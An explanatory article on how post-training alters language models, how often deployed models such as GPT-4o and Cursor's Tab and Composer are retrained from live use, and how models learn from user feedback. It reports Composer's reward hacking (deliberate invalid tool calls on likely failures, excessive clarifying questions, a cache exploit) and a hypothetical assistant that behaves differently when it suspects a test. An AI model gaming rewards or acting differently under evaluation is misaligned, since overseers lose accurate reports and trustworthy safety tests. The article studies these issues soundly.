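Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model has to limit its own options to write a long, coherent answer. When a chat model continued its own text, its most likely next token had an average probability of almost 90%, compared with well below 70% for base models. On text written by people, the chat models were slightly less certain than the base models. Across 100 answers to the same prompt, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in about 60 on average. The researchers call these recurring phrases anchor spans and suggest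 that the phrases serve as an outline. They argue that a model needs a predictable future to act towards a goal, but has to preserve the real uncertainty in other people's text to predict it.

Other results in the same paper favour the Bayesian reading. Base models' internal states predicted chat models' text better than chat models' internal states predicted base models' text, as if the chat models' answers were a subset of what the base models might write. Li and colleagues also cite work in which prompting a base model partly reproduced the effect of RLHF. Both results are expected if fine-tuning works by conditioning the base model, but changes to the weights are left to explain the part of the effect that prompting did not reproduce.

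### Newer models and a test with human decisions

Llama 2 is from 2023, and post-training has become far more elaborate since. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, measured how well more recent open models compress a mixture of books, web pages, code and papers, which amounts to measuring their next-token loss. Post-training made the models worse at predicting text, especially the latest ones, such as Qwen3, which went through several stages of reinforcement learning.

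The base version of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model with 36 billion weights, had a loss of 2.61 bits per token. The efficiency score that Yuan and colleagues report for the finished chat model implies a loss of about 3.20 bits, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 16% to 11%. This increase in loss is about as large as the increase from Qwen3's 4-billion-weight base model to its 0.6-billion-weight one, which is about 0.56 bits. Including synthetic instruction data in Seed-OSS's pretraining raised the loss by only about 0.002 bits, so exposure to this kind of text did almost no harm by itself.

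Yuan and colleagues attribute the damage to reinforcement learning, but comparing a base model with a finished one can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of supervised fine-tuning. The damage may also vary by type of text. *BehaviorBox* (2025) reports that perplexity, another measure of next-token loss, rose by more than 4 from Llama-2-7B to its chat version and by nearly 3 from OLMo-7B to its DPO version. Yet the Llama chat version was better on 17 of the 26 kinds of text where the method found that one model had an advantage. These 17 included some narrative styles and web markup, while the base model was better at source information and archival formatting.

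Another objection is that these tests are unfair to chat models, which expect special markers around each turn of a conversation and don't get them in plain text. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, controlled for this. They had 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predict 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games. In one game, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum of money that lost value each round. The researchers gave each model the rules and the history, then measured how closely its probabilities for "accept" and "reject" tracked what the person did.

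The base model predicted people's choices better than the post-trained model in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. When both models got plain text, the base model was still better five times as often as it was worse, and the ratio was similar when both got the chat format. Telling the models to predict what a human would do didn't help the post-trained ones. The researchers discarded about half of the possible comparisons, mostly because a model gave too little probability to the available choices or because neither model predicted people well, but they report that the result holds under other cut-offs.

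The pattern reversed in simpler situations. Post-trained models won about four times as often as they lost on one-round games, and about twice as often on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history. In the one-round games, their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. People's choices were often fairly close to it too. The post-trained models underestimated how much people retaliate, return favours and hold grudges over several rounds. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts a model's predictions from what people do towards what people endorse.

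This result is more specific than a rise in loss on web pages, and it fits surprisingly well with the view that a preference-trained model is a predictor conditioned on approval. It also shows why such a predictor can predict human behaviour poorly. Most of the post-trained models had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so the experiment doesn't show which stage caused the shift.

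### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct, and likewise for other probabilities. The pretraining loss encourages calibration, but preference training does not.

GPT-4 is the best-known case. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits post-training with improving the model's factuality. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the same report as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, even when accuracy improves.

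Later work suggests that the training loss causes the miscalibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared the base model Mistral-7B with two models derived from it, one with supervised fine-tuning and one that also had DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The paper's theory predicts this result because the other two were trained with losses that are lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

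*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained copies of it on the same data with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or DPO. Supervised fine-tuning restored good calibration. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by making answers more accurate, but didn't fix the underlying problem. The loss of calibration therefore seems reversible, at least on the kinds of question in the training data.

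The chat format may be part of the problem. Instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it appears as the user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies this as a basic cause of miscalibration and proposes a remedy that requires no retraining. If changing the input can improve a model's confidence estimates, the weights must still hold some of the relevant information.

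These experiments concern answers to questions, and a model could be well calibrated on such answers while predicting web pages badly. Still, they show that while supervised fine-tuning changes which text a model predicts, preference training also changes whether the model's probabilities are estimates of anything.

Loss of variety is a less reliable sign of the second change. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports diversity scores after each stage of training. The average of one set of eight scores fell from 0.38 for the base model to 0.21 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.13 after DPO, and was still 0.13 in the final model. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the fall in six of the eight. A model can therefore become much more repetitive while it is still being trained to predict text.

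### How deep the changes go

Experimental evidence supports the view that preference training adds only a thin layer. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning left performance on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it substantially.

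The reason appears to be that reinforcement learning uses on-policy data. Suppose any recipe that includes grams counts as a success. A model that starts with the probabilities in the recipe example can succeed every time by dropping the answer in cups and keeping the other two at their original odds of three to one. This gives a KL divergence of 0.92 from the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning on grams-only answers produces a model that succeeds just as often but has a divergence of 2.30. Reinforcement learning tends to find the closer solution because it reweights answers the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, it converges to the closest policy that always succeeds.

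That policy is also the starting model conditioned on success, where successful outputs have a likelihood of 1 and all others 0. So the Bayesian reading can hold even when the objective has no explicit penalty, though Korbak and colleagues did not claim this. The KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting better than the size of the weight changes did. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models.

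The experiment is limited evidence about chat models because it started from a model that had already been through post-training, rewarded correct answers instead of preferred ones, and measured benchmark skills instead of the prediction of ordinary text. The closest successful policy can also be far from the starting model if that model rarely succeeds. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know whether the pattern holds at the scale of the largest models.

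The number of changed weights has proved a poor measure of how deeply training changes a model. Mukherjee and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning alters only a small part of a network. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the unchanged weights in their own runs to rounding. They had stored weights in bfloat16, a compact format in which a weight near 0.191 can move only in steps of about 0.001, so a smaller change may be lost. When they used a more precise format, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse. Many small changes can also matter more than a few large ones, so even a correct count would be a poor guide to behaviour.

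The evidence is mixed. Murthy and colleagues found that the balance between informing and pleasing shifted most in the first quarter of preference training, while differences between the starting models persisted. *Represented but misread* (2026) argues that post-training changes how models turn what they represent internally into answers. In six of the 18 comparisons in one set, models' answers became clearly less sensitive to the differences they were supposed to detect, but three of those six results did not hold when the researchers reworded or rearranged the prompt. The study supports a change in how models use information more than a loss of that information, and the change isn't uniform.

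### Three meanings of "still a predictor"

If "predictor" refers to the output format, every chat model is one by definition, because it still assigns a probability to each possible next token. No experiment could show otherwise. The probabilities are also the exact odds of each token appearing next in the model's own text, since software draws the tokens from them. By this standard, a chess program that assigns probabilities to moves and picks one at random according to them is a predictor too.

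If "predicts" refers to the training objective, the answer changes when preference training begins. After RLHF or DPO, a model's probabilities reflect approval as well as frequency, and the calibration results suggest that this makes a practical difference. Supporters of the fixed-predictor view can coherently reply, following Korbak and colleagues, that the model predicts approved answers. But this reply gives up the claim that the model only reproduces patterns in its training text, because the approval comes from labellers and the developer's choice of β.

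The third meaning concerns the model's internal mechanism, where the evidence is least settled. Post-trained models reuse much of what pretraining built, and reinforcement learning can add a skill while disturbing the others very little. But as Astral Codex Ten argues, a training objective doesn't determine how a model works inside. So although preference training changes the objective, it may not replace the mechanism that pretraining built, and even if that mechanism remains, its outputs may no longer mean what they did before.

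## Whether released models keep changing

Most chat models keep the same weights between updates, but the time between updates varies widely. OpenAI updated GPT-4o about every ten weeks on average, while Cursor has replaced the weights of its coding models every few hours. A model's weights can thus stay fixed during each answer but still change several times a day. Some researchers also doubt that a deployed model needs new weights to learn.

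### Updates every few weeks or months

Users can't always tell when a product gets new weights. OpenAI later admitted that it hadn't proactively announced its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. Users who noticed a change in ChatGPT's manner had no easy way to find out the cause.

Users also don't all get new weights at the same time. OpenAI rolled out the April release over two days and took about 24 hours to withdraw it. During these periods, two people asking ChatGPT the same question could get answers from different models.

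A model's behaviour can change even when its weights don't. Before OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o, it tried to reduce the harm quickly by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that its software puts before each conversation. These instructions are part of the model's input, like the user's messages. A sudden change in a model's answers is therefore weak evidence of new weights.

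Years earlier, researchers were already retraining models more often than this. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the paper behind the HH-RLHF dataset, Anthropic researchers described updating their reward models and policies roughly once a week with fresh human feedback. The feedback came from crowdworkers hired to talk to the models and choose between answers, not from customers of a released product.

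Current data policies may permit training on a conversation, but that doesn't mean the conversation will affect a model, or indicate when it might. In one case, Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly built Grok 4.5 using training data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor, which recorded how developers worked with coding agents. Those sessions changed the weights of a later model, not the one each developer was using at the time.

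Some developers may be updating general chat models more often. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on a blog for Tesla owners, claims that xAI's Grok 4.20 improved weekly through real-world use after its beta release in February 2026. The blog is a weak source for a technical claim, and weekly improvements could also come from changes to the software around the model.

Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, expected 2026 to bring a satisfying solution to continual learning, which means learning new things one after another without losing the old ones. By the end of November, no major developer of chat models seems to have announced one, though companies don't disclose all their methods. The November preprint about a model that edited its own weights falls well short of a solution. According to The Rio Times, each session started again from the original weights,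 so the gains did not accumulate, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

The table compares the reported cycles by how many could fit into the ten weeks between typical GPT-4o updates.

| System | Reported cycle | Most cycles in ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024–25 | About ten weeks | 1 |
| Anthropic's research models, 2022 | About a week | 10 |
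| Cursor's Composer | About five hours | 336 |
| Cursor's Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | 840 to 1,120 |

### Tab's reward for staying silent

Cursor's Tab model runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so it's better to show nothing when the code doesn't contain enough information for anyone to guess the next edit.

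Adding a filter can reduce bad suggestions. Jain describes a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, which found that Copilot used a small statistical model to score each situation from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted to use what the Tab model had already learned about code, so it trained the model itself to make fewer bad suggestions.

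Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when the chance that the user accepts it is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance has an average reward of 0.15, so Tab should show it, while one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15. To raise the threshold to 40%, Cursor would change the rewards to 0.6 for an accepted suggestion and −0.4 for a rejected one. These numbers are illustrative, and the reward that Cursor actually used also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to another part of the code and suggest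 more there.

This reward makes Tab a policy rather than a pure predictor. If the best guess about what the programmer will do next is an edit with a 20% chance of acceptance, a pure predictor would still offer it, but the best policy for this reward shows nothing. Cursor doesn't train Tab to state the probability of acceptance, although Jain presumes that the model comes to represent something like it internally.

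To update the weights, Cursor uses a result called the policy gradient theorem. If s is the state of the programmer's code and a is what Tab does, then

gradient of average reward = average of [reward(s, a) × gradient of log π(a|s)]

The gradient of log π(a|s) shows how to change each weight to make the action more probable. An accepted suggestion moves the weights in that direction, scaled by 0.75, and a rejected one moves them in the opposite direction, scaled by 0.25. If programmers accept a suggestion one time in four, the three rejections cancel out the one acceptance.

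This formula averages over the current model's actions. Suppose the model used to make a certain suggestion in 40% of similar situations, and an update cuts that to 10%. The old records contain the suggestion four times as often as the new model makes it, so averaging over them gives the wrong result. Cursor therefore releases the new checkpoint and collects fresh reactions, which is why the speed of the cycle matters so much.

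Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main gain was fewer interruptions. For example, if programmers had previously accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 25 of 79 and reject 54 instead of 75. These are the company's own figures, and the new model may have differed from the old one in other ways.

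### Composer's five-hour cycle

Developers normally train coding agents such as Composer in simulated environments. A simulated computer can closely match a real one, but Jackson and colleagues argue that the person directing the work is much harder to simulate. Training on real sessions avoids that problem, though the data is so noisy that each update needs a large batch.

Cursor tested the updates to Composer 1.5 on users of its Auto setting, which chooses a model for them. Edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delay fell 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it's hard to tell how much of this could be chance. A live loop may bring modest improvements, but they don't report how many checkpoints these changes took, so the gain from each five-hour cycle is unknown.

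The loop also taught Composer two ways to get a better reward without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. The first involved the tool calls Composer needs to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. If success earned 1, failure earned −1, and Composer had a 20% chance of success, attempting the task would earn −0.6 on average, while an invalid call would have no effect on training. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

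In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user to clarify the request. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward never discouraged further questions, and Composer's editing rate would have fallen steeply if Cursor had left the reward alone. Engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

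Tab's reward is similar in that showing nothing always earns zero. This works as intended for Tab, because the programmer loses very little when it shows nothing. But a programmer who has asked Composer for a change still needs it after Composer responds with a question, and the original reward didn't account for that.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also easier to catch, because real users complain when a model doesn't do its job. In a simulation, they say, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. This contrast seems too strong, because cheating in a simulation can also be caught. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a simulated task in which the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache, which the company discovered with monitoring tools. Cursor says monitoring also exposed Composer's excessive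 questions.

The five-hour cycle depends on users reacting quickly. Most of Composer's interactions were short enough for users to respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours at a time. Feedback would then arrive less often, but it would concern a finished piece of work and might be clearer. They are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. One company's coding habits could then shape the weights of its own version without changing anyone else's.

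### Whether Cursor's loop is still running

There is little evidence that Cursor continued the loop. A product page also titled *Introducing Composer 2.5* stated in August 2026, in the present tense, that Cursor used real interactions to ship an improved checkpoint several times a day. But that sentence seems to summarise the earlier article about Composer, so it may not describe what Cursor was doing that month. Cursor's research post on Composer 2.5 instead emphasises harder simulated tasks, of which Cursor used 25 times as many as it had for Composer 2.

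Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. The product became Grok Build on 30 November. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the interface has been rewritten and that users can still choose between models, which leaves open whether any model in the product still updates every few hours.

Even while the loop was running, it didn't use data from everyone, because Cursor offers a Privacy Mode that keeps customers' data out of training. A user in the Cursor forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)* quotes a company statement that more than half of all users have it on. The programmers whose reactions shaped the model may therefore have differed from the rest, for example by working on less confidential code.

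Weights could in principle change even more often. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in simulated sessions where the machines running the model can load new weights partway through an attempt at a task, so a newer version of the model can finish what an older one started. This happens during training, not while customers use the product, but it shows that developers keep weights fixed for a whole task by choice and not out of technical necessity.

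### Can a longer input replace new weights?

Frequent updates matter less if a model can learn enough from its input. Patel sets out this case in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* before arguing against it. Training a model takes far more examples than a person needs, the argument goes, but developers pay for it once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. Users need the model to learn well within a session, and models have been getting better at this. Employers often report that new staff take six months to become useful. If six months of experience fitted into a model's input, the model might become useful without new weights.

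Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already accept about 2 million tokens, or roughly 25 novels, according to Transformer. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, and a person speaking continuously at an ordinary pace for that long would produce around 12 million tokens, six times that limit. Good notes could be far shorter than a full transcript, but a full record of office work would be larger than this estimate because images and video use many more tokens than text.

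Nathan Lambert calls continual learning a "nerd snipe", meaning a problem that fascinates researchers more than its importance warrants. He expects that, even without it, larger systems will become indistinguishable from human learners. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more limited claim that models at roughly their current level could transform society even if nobody solved the problem. He could be right even if long inputs turn out to be a poor substitute for learning.

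Patel first replies that current training can cover only some kinds of task. A program can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item from an online shop, but reinforcement learning also needs thousands of attempts from the same starting point, and a shop will block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers can solve this by building a copy of the shop, but they can't copy an election campaign or a new business, where the result may take years and depends on circumstances that never recur. A model would have to learn such skills from small amounts of real experience, much of which appears only after release.

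Patel then argues that this experience has to change the model's weights. A model keeps intermediate results for every token in its input, so it needs more memory as the input gets longer. A system that served millions of people couldn't keep adding all their experience to one input. Changing the weights forces the model to compress what it has seen, which Patel thinks helps it find general rules. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing goes to running models for users, and complains that almost none of this work improves the models.

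This argument is strong for knowledge that many users could share, such as how a common accounting program behaves, but weaker for facts about one person, such as a baker's preferred units, which fit in a short stored note. Patel's comparison with human memory also proves less than he suggests, because people rely heavily on written records at work and a machine needn't store information as a brain does.

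### Why new training erases old skills

If learning has to change the weights, developers face the problem of catastrophic forgetting. Suppose, for example, that a model has only two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has learned to output 2 when both inputs are 1, with both weights equal to 1. The developer then wants it to output 3 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.

Training on the new example alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, because w₂ had no effect on the error. The model now gets the new example right but wrongly outputs 4 for the old one. Setting w₁ to 3 and w₂ to −1 would make both answers right, but training couldn't find that solution because the old example was no longer in the data.

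A language model's billions of weights each serve many purposes, so training on new material can erase what the model learned earlier. The Transformer article reports that researchers first saw this kind of forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and that there is some evidence it gets worse in larger language models. It contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in patterns that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes more gradually.

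The most direct remedy is to mix old material into the new training data, as the two-weight example suggests. Another is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. A developer can remove these later or keep a separate set for each customer. LoRA works well for small changes but less well for large changes in skill. Google's Titans design, published in December 2024, gives a frozen model a small memory module whose weights change in response to unexpected input, so part of the model would keep changing while someone used it.

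The choice of training data also matters. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs damaged its other skills much less than supervised fine-tuning did. This is encouraging for training on live user feedback, which also uses the model's own outputs, but a few hours of careful training don't show what happens after thousands of updates.

ParallelEvents, a 2026 benchmark from the Georgia Institute of Technology, tested whether models can learn new facts through updates to their weights. Inc. Russia reports that it contains 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, with invented elections, disasters and sports results that no model could have seen in pretraining. The researchers' method, Synapse, uses a second language model to turn the events into synthetic news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers, then trains the first model on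 them.

With Synapse, Llama 3.1 answered 73.67% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.32% with one of the best alternative methods. The figures for Gemma 3 were 79.07% and 53.73%. The advantage was largest on questions that required a model to connect several events. But the retrained models were sometimes worse at recalling exact numbers, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and looking these up in a database worked better. The researchers suggest combining the two approaches. They haven't yet tested Synapse on a continuous stream of real news, so the results don't show whether it would still work after repeated updates.

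### Moving experience from notes into weights

A model can also write its own notes on what happened after release and then train on them. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, developed a method for this at Microsoft Research. It doesn't need numerical rewards or human labels, and the developer doesn't need access to the place where the model is working. The method repeats four steps:

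1. The released model performs tasks, and the software records its actions and the text that comes back.
2. The model reads these records one after another and writes down general lessons, adding to its earlier notes.
3. A frozen copy of the model receives the notes as part of its input and acts as a teacher. The model in training gets the same situation without the notes, writes a response, and adjusts its weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
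4. The developer releases the updated model, which collects new records.

The training loss is the average, over the tokens of the response, of

KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_teacher(·|notes, x))

where x is the situation so far. Suppose the model without notes gives "grams" a probability of 10% and "cups" 90%, while the teacher with its notes gives them 80% and 20%. The loss at that token is 1.15, and it reaches zero when the model gives the teacher's probabilities without needing the notes.

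Like RLHF, the method amounts to minimising the KL divergence from an ideal policy, which here is the model's own behaviour when its input contains useful information. It therefore turns in-context learning into a lasting change to the model's weights.

Dong and colleagues tested it on two text games without telling the models the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid with two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target on a six-by-six grid. After each move, the game described the result and showed the new map.

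| Source of help | Sokoban: in the input | Sokoban: in the weights | Frozen Lake: in the input | Frozen Lake: in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | – | 7.3% | – |
| Raw records | 10.9% | 7.8% | – | – |
| Model's own notes | 18.2% | 21.4% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| Larger model's notes | – | – | 18.0% | 22.7% |

The figures are the share of games won by a 4-billion-weight model in Sokoban and a 1.7-billion-weight model in Frozen Lake. The notes helped much more than the raw records, and training on the notes helped more than reading them. The smaller model also did better with its own notes than with a larger model's, perhaps because the larger model's strategies were too hard for it to follow. Repeating the cycle brought further gains, and by the third round on Frozen Lake the model's responses were about 30% shorter.

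These results support Patel's view, but the comparison between notes and weights was uneven. Each round of training used at least 1,280 additional game records that the model reading the notes never saw. Dong and colleagues suggest that these records helped the trained model outperform its teacher. The notes were also limited to a few thousand tokens, and larger models may make better use of long inputs. The experiment therefore shows that updating the weights can improve on notes alone, but it doesn't rule out that notes could work as well under other conditions.

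The method also caused little forgetting. Accuracy on a separate instruction-following test stayed close to its starting level when the model trained on its own responses, but fell clearly when it trained on the teacher's. This agrees with what Shenfeld and colleagues found about on-policy data.

The games are much simpler than work for human users. Their feedback isn't a number, but it is reliable because it clearly shows whether a move was legal or the player fell into a hole. A user, by contrast, may be mistaken, give no reason for a complaint, or want something that other users don't. Notes about a game's rules are also true for everyone who plays it, unlike notes about one baker's preferred units.

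Cursor used a related technique to train Composer 2.5, a commercial model. When the model called a nonexistent tool during training, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point. It then trained the model to match the resulting probabilities without the reminder, so that the model learned to make the better choice on its own. Cursor describes this as training before release, so it isn't evidence that Composer learned from its users in the same way.

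### How a safety evaluation goes out of date

Frequent updates also affect safety testing. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that current safety testing relies on a developer freezing a model before evaluators examine it, so that users get the same weights the evaluators tested. If the model keeps learning after release, the evaluation describes an earlier version than the one people are using.

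The article describes a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot that passes its safety tests and then learns from users for six months. It becomes better at exploiting software vulnerabilities through legitimate discussions with security researchers. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most turn out to have a good reason, so training gradually makes it refuse less often. It might also learn to behave more cautiously when a conversation resembles a test. The article says that continual learning at scale hasn't reached the most advanced models.

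Safety training and later updates change the same weights, so later updates can weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests, just as they can weaken its skills. Developers can't reliably remove one harmful thing a model has learned from its weights. If they have kept old checkpoints, they can restore one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but the model then loses everything else it has learned since.

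Cursor's loop suggests that a model can be tested even if it keeps changing, since the company tests each checkpoint before releasing it. But if an outside institute needed two weeks to examine a checkpoint, a five-hour loop could produce 67 more before the report was ready. Tests for regressions in coding ability also may not cover the dangers a safety institute would look for.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a developer accepts each new checkpoint if its refusal rate on dangerous requests is no more than half a percentage point below the previous one's. Twenty updates could then lower the rate by 10 points, which at five hours each would take just over four days. Comparing every checkpoint with the version that evaluators originally tested would avoid this. The Oxford article proposes limits on drift based on this idea, under which a model that moved too far from its tested version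 would need a new evaluation.

A good measure of distance is difficult to choose. KL divergence is an obvious candidate, but averaging it over ordinary prompts can hide a serious change on rare ones. Suppose an update affects only one prompt in 10,000 and raises the chance of a dangerous answer to that prompt from 1% to 100%. The KL divergence is about 4.6 for that prompt but less than 0.0005 on average over all prompts. The limit would have to cover dangerous prompts separately, and somebody would have to know which prompts to include.

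The article also proposes logging what a model learns from its users, keeping safety behaviour in separate weights that later training can't change, and giving regulators continuous access. It warns that constant testing could teach a model to pass the tests if the tests became part of its training data. A developer could reduce that risk by excluding evaluators' conversations from the training data.

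Another proposal is to monitor the internal features that produce refusals, which might reveal damage before the model's answers change. That would require tools that can follow a feature through many updates, and current methods mostly describe a model at one point in time. Even a complete record of the weights would miss some changes in a product's behaviour, such as the one OpenAI made by editing GPT-4o's system prompt.

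## How much a model can learn from users' reactions

A model can learn from users' reactions only what those reactions contain. If a user reacts with a heart to a bread recipe the model wrote, this shows that the user liked something about it. The reply "I measure in grams" shows what to change, and a corrected recipe shows the whole answer the user wanted. Updating the model's weights more often lets it use this information sooner but doesn't add to it.

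Chatbots learned from their users before ChatGPT existed. In 2019, Hancock and colleagues let a chatbot extract new training examples from its own conversations, as Kongsilp recounts in *Learning through Discernment* (2026). In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2023) collected good-or-bad ratings, written comments and reasons for failure from people who talked to a chatbot that could search the internet. They compared several ways of training on this feedback, and a model called DIRECTOR did best. Both projects asked people for feedback, while much of the later work uses what people do or write without being asked.

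### Hearts as a reward

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to mark it with a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, turned these hearts into a reward. They chose hearts over thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts correlated more strongly with whether a new user was still active in the second week.

About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart. The training set contained a million answers, including 100,000 with hearts, and at a rate of 0.1% it takes about 100 million messages to collect that many hearts. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict whether an answer had a heart, given the answer and up to ten earlier turns. They counted every answer without a heart as a negative example, although most of those users had probably just not reacted.

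Hearts carry very little information. If 0.1% of messages get a heart, each message's heart status carries about 0.011 bits on average, so a record covering a million messages holds at most about 11,400 bits, as much as 1,400 characters of uncompressed text. That may be enough to reveal a general taste for a certain tone, but not much about individual facts.

The resulting reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average score it gave each version on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues then trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights on the heart reward together with rewards for helpfulness and safety, which were both fitted to paid annotators' judgements. They varied only the multiplier on the heart reward, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

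| Multiplier on the heart reward | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The percentages for hearts are relative changes. With the largest multiplier, hearts rose from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The smaller gain was barely significant, since its margin of error runs from under 1% to about 19%.

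Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and companionship, and the model's tone became more cheerful. The model also learned to produce farewells. Users often put a heart on the last message of a friendly conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. One trained version responded to a greeting with a farewell, and the version with the largest multiplier kept producing farewells in response to a user typing gibberish. Responses from both trained versions contained about half as many follow-up questions as the original's.

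The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. It also gave low scores to some correct refusals, because people rarely react to a refusal with a heart. Paid labellers sometimes reward sycophancy too, but a developer can give them instructions and ask them about accuracy separately.

### What follow-up messages contain

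A written reply can explain what was wrong with an answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in 109 conversations from two public collections: LMSYS, which comes from Chatbot Arena, and WildChat, which comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 users' second messages contained feedback on the previous answer, as did 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onwards. The figures for WildChat were 30 of 34 and 85 of 86. Praise was rare, and most of the feedback was negative, with users rephrasing a request, pointing out a mistake or asking for something missing.

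Finding feedback automatically was harder. Given whole conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only about 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and about 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. Praise was also an unreliable guide to quality. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones, and users tended to praise the model for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many users were trying to get harmful answers and used praise to encourage the model. Training a model to repeat whatever users praised would make it more willing to comply with harmful requests.

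Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. A stronger model wrote two new versions of each answer that had led to a complaint, one with the complaint in its input and one from the original request alone. A reward model then compared the two. It scored the version that used the complaint higher only 19% of the time without the complaint in its own input, and 48% of the time with it, so using the complaint gave no advantage in either case. Training on the versions that used complaints improved results on MT-Bench, a set of short questions that researchers wrote, but not on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests.

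Part of the problem is that a complaint can reveal a wish that the original request didn't mention. A judge has no reason to prefer a recipe in grams without being told that the user measures in grams. But a judge can also miss a real correction, as Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026). They planted errors in answers to 500 difficult requests, for example by reversing cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. Two models then tried to repair the answers with and without simulated feedback that explained the fix. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 cases with feedback from real conversations.

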